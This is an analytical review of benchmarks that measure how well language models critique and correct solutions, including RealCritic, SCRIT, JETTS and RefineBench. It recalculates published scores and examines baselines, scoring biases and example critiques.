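RealCritic has 2,093 solutions to questions from eight datasets, and half of the solutions are correct. Five datasets cover mathematics: GSM8K, MATH, College Math, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. The other three are ARC-Challenge (school science), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU-STEM, which are usually multiple-choice.

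The critic reads a question and a solution, then writes a critique and a corrected solution in a single output. A program computes the closed-loop score by comparing the answer in the corrected solution with the answer key. Neither the critique nor its verdict affects this score.

RealCritic has three modes. In self-critique, a model critiques its own solutions. In cross-critique, it critiques the benchmark's collected solutions, which come from other models. In iterative critique, it critiques and corrects its own previous correction over several rounds.

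RealCritic also counts separately the wrong answers that the critic makes right and the right answers that it makes wrong. Suppose a share *a* of the solutions is correct at the start, the critic spoils a share *s* of the correct ones, and it fixes a share *f* of the wrong ones. The accuracy afterwards is

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)f

In cross-critique, *a* is one half, so a critic that returns every solution unchanged scores 50%. A critic's gain over this baseline is (*f* − *s*)/2.

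### Self-critique

Tang and colleagues tested six models in self-critique. Five, including GPT-4o, lost 1.8 to 5.1 points of accuracy on average across the datasets. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gained 3.3 points.

The formula shows why accuracy is hard to improve in this mode. To improve, a model that starts at 60% accuracy has to correct its wrong answers at more than one and a half times the rate at which it turns right answers wrong. A model that starts at 90% has to correct them at more than nine times that rate.

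In *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials-science questions, five models without extended reasoning spoiled 342 answers and improved 233 when they tried to correct themselves, which lowered accuracy by 2.1%. About 70% of the changes from correct to wrong came from false criticism, in which the model claimed to find an error in a correct solution and changed it. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones, which fits the formula.

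Larger and newer models can lose accuracy too. *ReCrit* challenged Alibaba's Qwen3-max after it had answered biology questions, and the model's accuracy fell from 51.16% to 48.84%. About 7% of its answers changed from right to wrong, so nearly 5% must have changed from wrong to right. The challenges were stock phrases with no information about the answer, so this tests how well a model keeps a correct answer more than it tests critique.

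Some studies find gains. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that correction methods raise average accuracy, particularly on complex reasoning, though some of the methods use outside help. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) compared refinement with and without an explicit critique step. The step helped in most settings, and it helped the very small Qwen2.5-1.5B most, raising its score from 0% to 6.67% on AIME25, from 27.5% to 32.5% on AMC and from 55.6% to 58.0% on MATH500. The AIME25 gain is only two problems out of 30, and the MATH500 gain is 12 out of 500.

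### Cross-critique

All six models beat the do-nothing baseline in cross-critique, with gains ranging from 5.1 points for GPT-4o to 15.6 for o1-mini. By the formula, GPT-4o's rate of fixing wrong solutions was about 10 points higher than its rate of spoiling correct ones, while o1-mini's was 31 points higher.

Many of the same researchers later used RealCritic to test a critic they had trained. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes their method, SCRIT, in which a model learns from critiques it wrote itself. The paper reports scores on the incorrect solutions alone and on the balanced set, so we can calculate how many correct solutions each critic spoiled. The third column below assumes that the incorrect solutions in the two tests were the same or equally hard.

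| Critic | Wrong solutions fixed | Correct solutions spoiled | Accuracy on the balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.7% | 24% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B after SCRIT | 50.0% | 26% | 62.1% |
| o1-mini | 51.6% | 20% | 65.7% |

Every critic turned at least a fifth of the correct solutions into wrong ones. Training taught Qwen to fix many more of the wrong solutions, but didn't teach it to leave correct ones unchanged. The trained Qwen fixed almost as many as o1-mini, and most of o1-mini's remaining lead comes from making fewer correct solutions wrong.

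Some of the science results were very poor, which the averages don't show. In the original study, Tang and colleagues found that critiquing tended to lower accuracy on GPQA and MMLU-STEM. In the later scores, Qwen2.5-72B reached only 31.1% on GPQA and 42.1% on MMLU-STEM, where leaving every solution unchanged would have scored 50%. By the same calculation as in the table, it corrected 16% of the wrong GPQA solutions and made 54% of the correct ones wrong. o1-mini also scored below the baseline on GPQA, at 45.3%, but reached 57.9% on MMLU-STEM.

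Some of these failures may have little to do with critique. *ReCrit* notes that scores on multiple-choice science questions are sensitive to how a model formats its answer and to any extra text around it. It uses a separate model to put the final answer in a standard form before scoring. SCRIT raised Qwen's accuracy on MMLU-STEM by 22.6 points, to 64.7%, although its training data consisted of mathematics problems. No other dataset improved by more than 6 points, and this jump accounts for nearly two thirds of the average gain in the table. The training may have taught Qwen to find errors in science solutions, but it may also have taught it to state its answer in a form the scoring procedure could recognise.

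The later study also had all three critics review Qwen's own solutions. Accuracy after the critiques was 61.7% with Qwen as its own critic, 62.9% with the trained version and 65.8% with o1-mini. Tang and colleagues count the trained version's result as an improvement over Qwen's self-critique. But Qwen2.5-72B was one of the models that lost 1.8 to 5.1 points through self-critique in the original study. If the same losses apply here, its solutions were between 63.5% and 66.8% correct before critique. The trained critic would then still have lowered accuracy, and o1-mini would have changed it by between −1 and +2 points.

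### Solving the problem instead

As on CriticBench, a critic can solve the problem itself and present its answer as a correction. To see how well this strategy would score, one can compare each model's cross-critique score with its accuracy when it answers the questions directly.

| What the model does | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Returns every solution unchanged | 50% | 50% |
| Critiques and corrects (the actual result) | 55.1% | 65.6% |
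| Ignores the solution and solves the problem | 58.6% | 59.3% |
| Judges every solution correctly and solves only the wrong ones afresh | about 79% | about 80% |

GPT-4o would have scored 3.5 points higher if it had ignored the given solutions and solved the problems from scratch, so its 5.1-point gain over the do-nothing baseline is not evidence that its critiques helped. o1-mini appears to score 6.3 points higher when it critiques than when it solves from scratch.

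The last row estimates the score a model would get from perfect verdicts without any critique. It assumes that the model can solve the same share of questions with wrong solutions as of the rest, which is optimistic because wrong solutions are more common on hard questions. Even so, the estimate is so far above the actual results that a very accurate judge with average problem-solving ability could probably beat both models without explaining any errors. A high RealCritic score could therefore reflect good verdicts, good problem solving, good critiques, or a mixture.

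Tang and colleagues knew that a critic might skip the critique and simply answer the question. They checked the outputs afterwards and found that about 98% followed the instructions, but they didn't use this check in the scoring. The models nearly always wrote a critique as asked, but the check can't establish that the correction depended on it. OpenAI hides most of o1-mini's reasoning, so an outside reader can't tell whether the model had solved the problem before it started writing its critique.

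Models probably make some use of the solution they critique. A critic that ignored it would be equally accurate on right and wrong solutions, apart from differences in difficulty. In the later scores, Qwen2.5-72B ended with the right answer for about 76% of the correct solutions and 40% of the wrong ones. Harder questions explain some of this gap, but correct solutions probably also help the critic and wrong ones mislead it.

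*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) separates these effects more cleanly in an experiment with small code models of three sizes, which had several attempts at each programming task. After a failure, a model either saw its failed program with the results of running it, saw the failed program with placebo feedback, or started again without seeing anything. The advantage of real feedback over the placebo was 0.0, 2.6 and 0.8 points for the models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Seeing the failed program with a placebo was worse than starting again, by 6.1 points for the smallest model and 6.9 for the middle one.

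This supports Lin and colleagues' suspicion that an old wrong answer can make the new one worse. It also shows that the do-nothing baseline can mislead. The models that revised their own programs improved on their first attempts, so without the other two groups the feedback would have looked helpful. Only the 7-billion-parameter model could revise without a clear loss. When it also wrote a reflection on its failure, it scored 0.8 points higher than when it started afresh, which could be chance, and it produced two and a half times as much text. These are small models, though, and the feedback came from running the program, not from a critic.

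*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), in which a weak model critiques a stronger one, has another useful control. It compares the strong model's revisions when given a randomly chosen critique, a critique from a run that corrected a wrong answer, and a critique from a run that spoiled a correct one. If the text of a critique matters, the one that led to a correction should help again when the strong model reuses it. If the first correction was luck, that critique should do no better than the random one.

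### o1-mini's unusual direct scores

The case that o1-mini's critiques added something depends on its direct score of 59.3%, which looks too low. o1-mini answered only 68.1% of the ARC questions correctly, although they are school-level science questions, and only 20.1% of the College Math questions.

The later study gives other figures for o1-mini on the same two datasets.

| o1-mini's task | ARC-Challenge | College Math |
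|---|---|---|
| Answer the question directly | 68.1% | 20.1% |
| Correct a wrong solution | 74.9% | 34.8% |
| Correct solutions by Qwen2.5-72B | 93.9% | 47.0% |

When answering directly, o1-mini probably often gave the right answer in a form that the program failed to read, and the critique instructions happened to produce a more readable one. Starting from a wrong solution is unlikely to help a model, especially on ARC, where there is little to work out.

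The RealCritic average gives the eight datasets equal weight, so we can estimate the effect of replacing the two direct scores. Using the scores in the second row of the table would raise o1-mini's direct average from 59.3% to about 62% and reduce its advantage from critiquing from 6.3 points to 3.6. Using the third row would raise the direct average to about 66% and eliminate the advantage. The third row is generous, because Qwen's solutions were often right already. The second row is probably too strict, because it includes only questions that some model had answered wrongly.

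The self-critique result is doubtful for the same reason. An average gain of 3.3 points over eight datasets is about 26 points in total, and o1-mini could account for nearly all of them if its second pass only put its ARC answers in a readable form.

One of the original study's main conclusions also depends on these scores. Tang and colleagues observe that the conventional models solve problems about as well as o1-mini but do much worse in every critique mode, and they take this as a sign that critique is a separate strength of reasoning models. But if o1-mini's true direct score is several points higher, it was the better solver, and we would expect it to be the better critic too, given the link between solving and judging on JudgeBench and CriticBench.

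### The right step and the wrong reason

Naming the faulty step is a more specific test than giving a verdict, but Tang and colleagues found cases where a critic passed it without understanding the error. In a problem about counting handshakes, a critic named the same step as the human annotator but misunderstood the graph theory and gave 22 as the corrected answer instead of 12. In another case, the critic found the faulty step in the sum of a geometric series and then got the sum wrong.

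A second test therefore requires the critic both to identify the first wrong step in a solution, which people had marked, and to produce a correct solution. The critic may be one step off, because the annotators' choice was often debatable. For example, an error in recognising a pattern only becomes visible when the next step applies the pattern. The score is the same kind of F1 that *DeepCritic* uses. Qwen2.5-72B scored 37.8, its SCRIT version 45.0 and o1-mini 58.9. The gap between the SCRIT version and o1-mini is much wider here than on RealCritic, where they fixed nearly equal shares of the wrong solutions.

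The SCRIT training data contained a related fault. Qwen generated the critiques with a correct reference solution alongside the one under review. It tended to approve wrong solutions without a reference, but even with one it sometimes approved every step and then called the final step incorrect because the answers didn't match. Such a critique gives the correct verdict but doesn't show the generator where the mistake is.

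To remove these critiques, the researchers had Qwen check each corrected solution and kept the critique only if Qwen found no error. About half of the critiques passed overall, with rates ranging from 91.8% on GSM8K to 27.1% on olympiad problems. The check relies on the model's own judgement, so it probably lets some bad critiques through.

An experiment on this filter suggests that correction scores are not very sensitive to the quality of critiques. Training a critic without the filter lowered its average correction accuracy on RealCritic by only 0.8 points, from 56.8% to 56.0%, but lowered its score on the stricter test by 3.0, from 40.2 to 37.2. Favouring easier problems in the training data lowered correction accuracy by 0.6 points and raised the stricter score by 2.1. These differences could be partly noise, but they are consistent with the view that a critic can often reach the right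 answer without locating the error. Faults in its critiques would then show up more clearly on a test that also requires it to identify the wrong step.

Developers can also use the corrected answer as a reward. *RefCritic* (2025) trained a critic by reinforcement learning with two rewards, one for an accurate verdict and one for feedback that led another model to a better solution. It reports that fine-tuning on example critiques was not enough to produce thorough ones, and that the two rewards made critiques deeper and more useful. The trained critic could also identify the step where an error occurred, although it was not rewarded for doing so. This is some evidence that rewarding useful feedback improves more than just the correction.

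### Repeated rounds

Iterative critique gives a model more chances to find or introduce errors. In the original study, conventional models could also end up below their starting accuracy in this mode, and o1-mini again did best.

Later work suggests that most of the benefit comes early. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) tracked a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as it revised its solutions to MATH500 problems. After one revision, 35% of the solutions had reached a fixed point, where further revision no longer changed them. By the time the computing budget ran out, 75% had. The fixed point can be a wrong answer as easily as a right one, and further revision won't correct it.

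The method in that study stops revising a solution once it has settled and uses the remaining budget to start new ones. Even with this improvement, it only matched majority voting on three of five mathematical benchmarks with equal computation. Majority voting takes the most common answer from many solutions that the model writes independently. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, the first two attempts likewise produced about half of the gain that the small code models could reach in eight attempts, and the last attempts added almost nothing.

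So a comparison with a single fresh answer still favors iterative critique. A model that works on one solution for five rounds could have written several new ones instead, and the fair baseline is whatever it could achieve with those.

### Newer models and separate editors

o1-mini dates from 2024, and current reasoning models are much better at solving problems. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) tested whether several of them do better by continuing a line of reasoning or by starting again. It didn't involve critiques, but it bears on whether existing work is worth keeping. The study counts how many solved problems a model loses by following a fixed policy instead of making the better choice each time.

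| Model | Lost by always continuing | Lost by always restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9.74 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.14 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.10 | 1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.24 | 3.14 |

Restarting worked better for two of the models and continuing for the other two. Whether existing work helps or gets in the way varies by model, even among recent ones, so the solve-afresh baseline has to be measured for each.

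A reasoning model isn't automatically a good critic, either. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) tested a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on critiquing another model's answers to the 30 problems of AIME 2024. It corrected one wrong answer and made two right ones wrong. After fine-tuning on critiques by the full DeepSeek-R1, it corrected six and made one wrong. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that o1-mini's positive result did not come simply from reasoning at length before answering.

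*A²utoLPBench* (2026) compared self-critique and cross-critique with two models, DeepSeek-V4 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5. The models had to turn word problems into linear programs, which find the best value of a quantity under constraints. On their own, MiMo solved 13.2% of the problems and DeepSeek solved 26.4%. With DeepSeek as its critic, MiMo solved eight more problems and lost none. When MiMo critiqued DeepSeek, two correct answers became wrong, and DeepSeek did better with its own critiques. DeepSeek, the stronger model, was the better critic of both its own answers and MiMo's.

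In that study the critic's text goes back to the solver, so individual critiques can be examined. In one problem about moving goods between regions, MiMo had allowed only direct shipments from surplus regions to deficit regions. DeepSeek pointed out that the problem also permitted indirect routes, which identified exactly what MiMo needed to change. In another case, the critic reported only that the program had produced no output. MiMo then solved the problem, but it might have done so if simply asked to try again.

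RealCritic can't make this distinction because the same model writes both the critique and the correction. Some newer tests have a second model do the editing. For *EnGRICH*, Li and colleagues had two fixed models, Qwen3-32B and Ministral3-14B, revise answers to mathematics, coding and general questions using critiques, and compared the results with the same models' direct answers. This comparison provides the solve-afresh baseline that RealCritic's scoring lacks. But they also sampled several answers and selected among them before editing, and selection can raise accuracy without any critique.

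*ToolRM* (2025) tested critics of function calls, the structured commands a model uses to operate other software. A small model without extended reasoning wrote the calls, then edited them after reading a critique from a reasoning model of the same size. Accuracy was 11.4 points higher with the trained critic than with no critic, but only 2.0 points higher than with the same critic before training. Most of the gain therefore came from adding a reasoning model as critic rather than from training it. Such a critic may work out the correct call itself and write it into the critique, so that the editor only has to copy it.

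## JETTS: giving a judge's critique to another model

In RealCritic, one model writes both the critique and the corrected answer, so it can reach the right answer without using its own critique. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, had a judge write the critique and the generator that wrote the original answer use it to revise the answer. The judge never submits an answer, though it could still include one in its critique.

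JETTS (Judge Evaluation for Test-Time Scaling) is a benchmark from researchers at Salesforce. Test-time scaling means spending more computation when a model answers a question, instead of during training. A judge can contribute by choosing among several answers or by suggesting changes to one. JETTS measures both on the same questions, so we can compare how much a judge's verdicts and critiques help.

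### Choosing among answers

JETTS tests ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all fine-tuned for judging. Three are SFR-Judge models, which the same five researchers had developed. The eight generators have 6.7 to 72 billion parameters. Four are general-purpose models (Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 with 32 and 72 billion), two specialise in mathematics and two in code.

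The questions come from eight datasets:

- Mathematics: GSM8K, the hardest level of MATH, and the competition problems of CHAMP
- Code: HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench
- Following instructions: AlpacaEval and IFEval

Programs check the answers to six of these. GPT-4o grades CHAMP, and GPT-4 Turbo decides whether an AlpacaEval answer is better than its own.

In the reranking task, the generator writes ten answers to each question. It writes one greedily, taking the most probable token at every step, and samples the other nine at random. The judge compares every pair in both orders, which takes 90 comparisons. An answer earns a point for winning a pair and half a point if the two verdicts conflict, and the answer with the most points is the judge's choice.

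The score is called normalized helpfulness:

h = (judge − greedy) / (oracle − greedy)

Each term is an accuracy, and the oracle picks a correct answer whenever the ten include one. If the greedy answers are right 60% of the time, the oracle's 80% and the judge's choices 66%, h is 6/20 = 0.3. A judge that always returns the greedy answer gets an h of 0.

The best judges, Skywork-Critic 70B and SFR-Judge 70B, scored 0.177 and 0.171, or about a sixth of the possible improvement. The best scalar reward model scored 0.113. Four of the ten judges scored below zero. Judges helped most with instruction following and mostly made results worse on code. On GSM8K and MATH, no judge reliably beat a majority vote.

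Ordinary tests of verdict accuracy would not have predicted the size of these differences. Skywork's 8- and 70-billion-parameter judges are only about 4 points apart on RewardBench, but the smaller one scored 0.039 at reranking. RewardBench pairs answers from different models, whereas JETTS, like JudgeBench, takes all the answers to a question from one generator to limit differences in style.

JETTS also tests judges on step-level beam search, in which the judge guides an answer while the generator is writing it. The generator proposes ten versions of the next line, the judge keeps five, and the generator writes two continuations of each. The judges' results on this task correlated closely with their reranking results. The best judge scored 0.138, compared with 0.195 for a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, a scalar model trained to score individual steps.

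### Revising one answer

The refinement task uses the six of the ten judges that can critique a single answer, and only the four general-purpose generators. The judge reads the generator's greedy answer, writes a critique and gives a score. The generator then receives the question, its answer, the score and the critique, with instructions to follow the judge's recommendations or to reply "No revision needed" if the judge found nothing to improve. Any revised answer goes back to the judge, and this can repeat for up to nine revisions. Finally, the judge reranks the original answer and all the revisions to choose one.

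Starting with one answer and allowing nine revisions gives at most ten answers, the same number as in reranking. Zhou and colleagues argue that refinement is worth using only if it beats both the greedy answer and reranking, so they score it by the smaller of two ratios:

effective improvement ratio = min( refined / reranked, refined / greedy )

"Refined" is the accuracy of the answer chosen at the end of refinement, and "reranked" is the accuracy when the same judge chooses among ten separately written answers. A result above 1 means refinement beat both alternatives.

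Suppose a generator's greedy answers are right 60% of the time, and it works with two judges in turn.

| | Reranked | Refined | Refined / reranked | Refined / greedy | Effective improvement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 66% | 63% | 0.955 | 1.050 | 0.955 |
| Judge B | 57% | 59.8% | 1.049 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

The generator ends up with better answers with judge A, 63% against 59.8%, but A has the lower score. The score is the ratio of the refined accuracy to the greedy or reranked accuracy, whichever is larger. Good reranking therefore raises the baseline for a judge's critiques above the greedy accuracy, which is the baseline for a judge that reranks badly.

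If neither judge's critiques ever changed the generator's first answer, A would score 60/66 = 0.909 and B would score 1. The ratio can help a developer who already has judge A decide whether to use it for reranking or refinement, but it doesn't rank judges by the quality of their critiques.

This happened in the real results too. On MATH, Llama 8B's greedy answers were right 24.7% of the time. Refinement with SFR-Judge 70B raised that to 29.8%, but reranking with the same judge reached 36.7%, so its ratio was 0.813. Refinement with Themis, an 8-billion-parameter judge, raised accuracy only to about 26.4%, but its ratio was 1.067 because reranking with it lowered accuracy to about 21%.

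### The results for six judges

All six judges scored below 1. The last column of the table is the average of the published refined-to-greedy ratios over the four generators and eight datasets.

| Judge | Reranking (h) | Effective improvement ratio | Refined / greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.951 | 1.029 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 0.941 | 0.988 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 0.013 | 0.943 | 0.995 |
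| Prometheus-2 8x7B | −0.079 | 0.966 | 0.994 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 | 0.976 | 1.002 |
| Themis 8B | −0.149 | 0.996 | 1.000 |

The effective improvement ratio favours bad rerankers. The three judges that did harm at reranking have the three highest ratios, but this isn't evidence that bad judges write good critiques. In the last column, which doesn't have this bias, the best reranker comes first, and the other five judges are too close together to put in order.

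SFR-Judge 70B's 2.9% gain over the greedy answers comes almost entirely from one generator, Llama 8B. The gain averaged about 10% with that model and 0.4% with the other three generators. Some of the gain comes from the final reranking rather than the critiques.

Zhou and colleagues average over judges for each dataset and conclude that refinement can beat the greedy answer or reranking, but never both by a meaningful margin. In the individual results, refinement beat both in 36 of the 192 combinations of judge, generator and dataset, mostly by less than 1%. It beat both by more than 2% in nine combinations, all with Llama 8B as the generator. SFR-Judge 70B's largest gain was on CHAMP, where refinement with Llama 8B beat reranking by 6.5%. CHAMP has only 270 problems, so this amounts to about six more correct answers. With so many combinations, some gains of that size would occur by chance.

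### Few revisions and few new answers

Refinement gives the judge fewer good answers to choose from than reranking does. When Llama 8B wrote ten separate answers to each MBPP+ problem, at least one was correct for 76.5% of the problems. When it instead revised one answer using SFR-Judge 70B's critiques, the original or a revision was correct for only 59.5%, so even a perfect judge would have done much worse choosing among these. The original alone was correct for 54.5%.

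This is partly because the generators often stopped early. Llama 8B revised its answers far more often than the other three, and tended either to stop almost immediately or to use all nine rounds. Even so, the judge's final choice was more likely to be the original answer than any particular revision.

The judges' generous scores may have contributed. When they rated ten answers one at a time from 1 to 5, they often gave a large share of them a 4 or a 5, and the most lenient judge gave all ten the same high score. A high score and a favourable explanation give a generator little basis for revising its answer.

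For example, with critiques from Themis, the share of MBPP+ problems for which Llama 8B had at least one correct answer rose only from 54.5% to 55.3%. Themis's ratio of 0.996 is close to what a judge would get if its critiques had no effect.

However, more revision didn't necessarily lead to better answers. Prometheus-2 7B was the most successful at getting generators to revise, but the final answers didn't improve much. JETTS also reports the accuracy of the last revision, before the judge makes its final choice, which measures the effect of the critiques more directly. The next table gives the change from the greedy answer in percentage points, averaged over the four generators.

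| Judge | MBPP+ (greedy 67.8%) | IFEval (greedy 80.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFR-Judge 8B | −7.5 | +0.6 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | −6.2 | +1.0 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | +0.1 | +2.0 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| Prometheus-2 8x7B | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| Themis 8B | +0.3 | +0.1 |

Critiques from the two smaller SFR judges did substantial damage to working programs. The 70-billion-parameter version avoided this and was also the most helpful judge on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a required length or format. After the final selection, its refined answers on IFEval averaged 82.2%, above both the greedy answers and its own reranking at 81.3%. The margins are small, but they suggest that critiques from the best of these judges helped somewhat when the faults were easy to state and fix.

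Prometheus-2 7B's critiques had opposite effects on the two instruction-following datasets, lowering IFEval accuracy by 1.9 points but raising the AlpacaEval win rate from 36.9% to 39.2%. AlpacaEval depends on another model's preferences, which may favor the kind of polish the critiques suggested, even if the revised answer follows the instructions less exactly.

### Praise for wrong answers, complaints about right ones

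Zhou and colleagues read over 100 critiques and the revisions that followed, and found two common failures. In some cases, the judge praised a wrong answer for being clear or well organised, so the generator left the mistake in place. In others, the judge criticised minor points of style in a correct answer, which led to unnecessary revisions and sometimes to a wrong answer.

In one JETTS example of misplaced praise, the task was to count the squares, from 1 × 1 to 5 × 5, that contain the black square at the centre of a 5 × 5 grid. Qwen 72B counted 1, 4, 4, 4 and 1 for the five sizes, a total of 14. But nine 3 × 3 squares contain the centre, not four, so the correct total is 19. Refinement ended after SFR-Judge 70B wrote that the explanation was concise and easy to follow, and that the response "accurately counts" the squares of each size.

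In this case, both the verdict and the critique failed. The judge apparently hadn't counted the squares, so it could neither reject the answer nor identify what was wrong with it.

In the example of a needless complaint, Llama 8B had to find the cosine of an angle, given the sine of the neighbouring angle on a straight line. It correctly answered −24/25. This time the same judge called the response accurate but objected that it had more steps than necessary, and Llama then revised it through six rounds.

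The judge missed a small slip, the only error in the solution's reasoning. Two angles on a straight line add up to 180°, so the relevant rule is cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. Llama cited the rule for cos(θ + 180°), which has the same value but belongs to a different angle. A careful critic would have pointed this out and left the answer alone. The judge was right about the final answer, but its critique asked for a change that the solution didn't need.

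Some of this attention to style may come from the prompts. The standard rating prompt for the SFR judges has them assess whether a response precisely follows the instruction, and then its helpfulness, accuracy, level of detail and harmlessness. It also includes a rule that a response should contain neither more nor less than the instruction requires. Both published critiques repeat phrases from these rules. The prompt calls for feedback on quality, but doesn't call for the judges to locate errors or suggest fixes.

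Better prompts might therefore produce better critiques, but there is some evidence that changing the prompt may not be enough. Zhou and colleagues wrote special criteria for mathematics and code, which put correctness first, and tested them on SFR-Judge 8B at reranking. The criteria didn't remove the judge's weakness on those subjects. Perhaps the judges' training matters more than their instructions. Their developers had trained them to evaluate answers, whereas *RefCritic* later rewarded a critic for the improvement that followed its feedback.

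### Were the verdicts better than the critiques?

SFR-Judge 70B is the strongest evidence that a judge can have good verdicts and poor critiques. On MATH, the four general-purpose generators averaged 47.2% with their greedy answers. The average rose to 55.2% when the judge reranked ten answers, but only to 49.0% when it critiqued one answer. With the same judge, questions and generators, the verdicts added about four times as much as the critiques.

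However, the judge compared answers two at a time in reranking, whereas it rated a single answer from 1 to 5 when it wrote critiques for the generator. JETTS also tested reranking with single-answer ratings. With the standard rating prompt, the same judge's choices on MATH averaged 48.6%, slightly below the result of refinement.

So the critiques came from rating single answers, where the judge's verdicts weren't much use either. This weakens the claim that the judge knew which answers were wrong and failed to explain why. Comparing two answers may be easier than rating one because the judge can look for errors where the answers differ. The 1-to-5 scale also loses information, since many answers tied for first place. The 48.6% is an average over the tied answers.

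A more direct test would have the judge compare two answers, then give the generator its explanation of what was wrong with the losing one. JETTS doesn't include this test, so the large gap between reranking and refinement partly reflects the difference between pairwise and single-answer judging.

### What a newer or better-informed judge might change

The judges and generators in JETTS date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model like those that did so well on JudgeBench. A judge that works through the grid problem before commenting would probably notice the missing 3 × 3 squares. The results are good evidence about fine-tuned judges of that period but a poor guide to what current models can do.

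The comparison with reranking is also uneven, because JETTS matches the two methods by the maximum number of answers, not by computation. Refinement needs extra computation to write and read critiques, and its rounds have to run one after another, while reranking's ten answers can be written at once. But a generator that stops after one revision has produced only two answers, so the judge needs two comparisons instead of 90. Refinement may therefore often have used less computation than reranking.

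JETTS also has no control group of generators that revised their answers without a critique. CriticEval and the experiments with small code models showed that a second attempt can by itself raise or lower accuracy. Some of the damage to the MBPP+ programs could therefore have come from repeated rewriting rather than from the content of the critiques.

The later *CompassJudger-2* (2025), which describes a different, general-purpose judge, reports a more favourable result. Several models revised their answers to subjective tasks after reading this judge's critiques, and all of them improved on their initial scores. Critiques from another judge, RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-7B, often made the answers worse. This supports the view that the quality of the critic matters, but improving on the initial answers is the easier of JETTS's two requirements. A change of style can also count as an improvement on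 subjective tasks.

A stronger judge may not help if it lacks the information it needs. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) varied the information given to three judges across seven public benchmarks. It found that this information mattered more than the choice of judge, even though the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17.

Kumar and colleagues also had a system revise its answers using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the material the answers depended on. The revised answers scored lower than the originals in both question answering and instruction following. In instruction following, each further round of revision lowered the scores again. Scores still fell when the judge saw the user's request without the constraints, and when the judge came from another model family.

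The judges in JETTS saw the full question, including any constraints, so not seeing the constraints can't explain their results on IFEval. On code, they saw only the task and the program, and had to work out by reading whether the program passed its tests. The two smaller SFR judges did their worst damage on code, where many of the programs already worked.

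## Whether the critic or the generator is the obstacle

The generators in JETTS rarely improved their answers after reading a judge's critique. The critiques may have been poor, or the generators may have failed to use good ones. To separate these explanations, researchers can give a generator feedback they know is accurate and measure how much of it the generator uses in its revised answer, or they can keep the generator fixed and train the critic.

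Two studies from 2023 suggested that the critic was the main obstacle. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues had models revise their own answers to reasoning problems without outside information about whether the answers were right. The revisions brought no consistent improvement and could lower accuracy. In *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, but Can Correct Them!*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested finding an error separately from fixing it. Models were poor at locating a mistake in a chain of reasoning but could correct it once they knew where it was. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey of methods that use language as feedback, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues still identify the quality of the feedback as the main bottleneck when models critique themselves.

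### RefineBench: revising with and without the missing items

*REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares the two situations on the same questions. Its 1,000 problems cover 11 fields, including mathematics (32%), the humanities and social sciences (19%) and law (14%). Many come from the California bar exam, South Korean universities and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions.

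Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions about the answer. Some institutions supplied their own checklists, but for most problems, language models drafted one from a reference answer and the researchers revised it. Experts with doctorates reviewed 854 of the items and judged 96.1% of them appropriate.

GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer satisfies each item, and the answer passes only if it satisfies all of them. This rule is strict, since an answer with a 90% chance of satisfying each of ten independent items would pass only 35% of the time.

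A model gets up to five turns. In self-refinement, it sees its previous answer and decides whether to revise it or stop. In guided refinement, it also receives the checklist items that the answer failed. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed at each turn.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turns 2, 3, 4 and 5 without feedback | Turns 2, 3, 4 and 5 with the failed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 30.7, 31.1, 31.1, 31.3 | 76.4, 87.9, 92.3, 94.7 |
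| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 28.3, 29.2, 29.5, 29.1 | 64.8, 73.9, 76.9, 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8, 20.8, 20.8, 20.8 | 81.7, 94.3, 97.2, 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 8.5, 8.6, 7.9, 7.9 | 57.6, 77.7, 86.6, 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.8, 4.9, 4.8, 4.6 | 43.2, 59.2, 66.9, 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 1.0 | 15.9, 21.2, 26.4, 30.1 |

Without feedback, none of the 34 models gained or lost more than 2.6 points over the five turns. When shown the failed items, 11 of them passed more than 90% of the problems by the end. GPT-5 reached 79.0% with this guidance, and the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, reached only 64.9%. Lee and colleagues describe the guided results of proprietary and large open models as near-perfect, which is too generous to several of them.

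Three of these models were also generators in JETTS, where the best judge's critiques improved the answers of Llama 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B very little. On RefineBench, the same two models rose to 69.7% and 88.1% when told what was missing. The tasks differ, but this suggests that the larger generators in JETTS could have made use of better critiques. Llama 8B, however, still failed 70% of the RefineBench problems after four rounds of accurate feedback, although it gained the most from critiques in JETTS.

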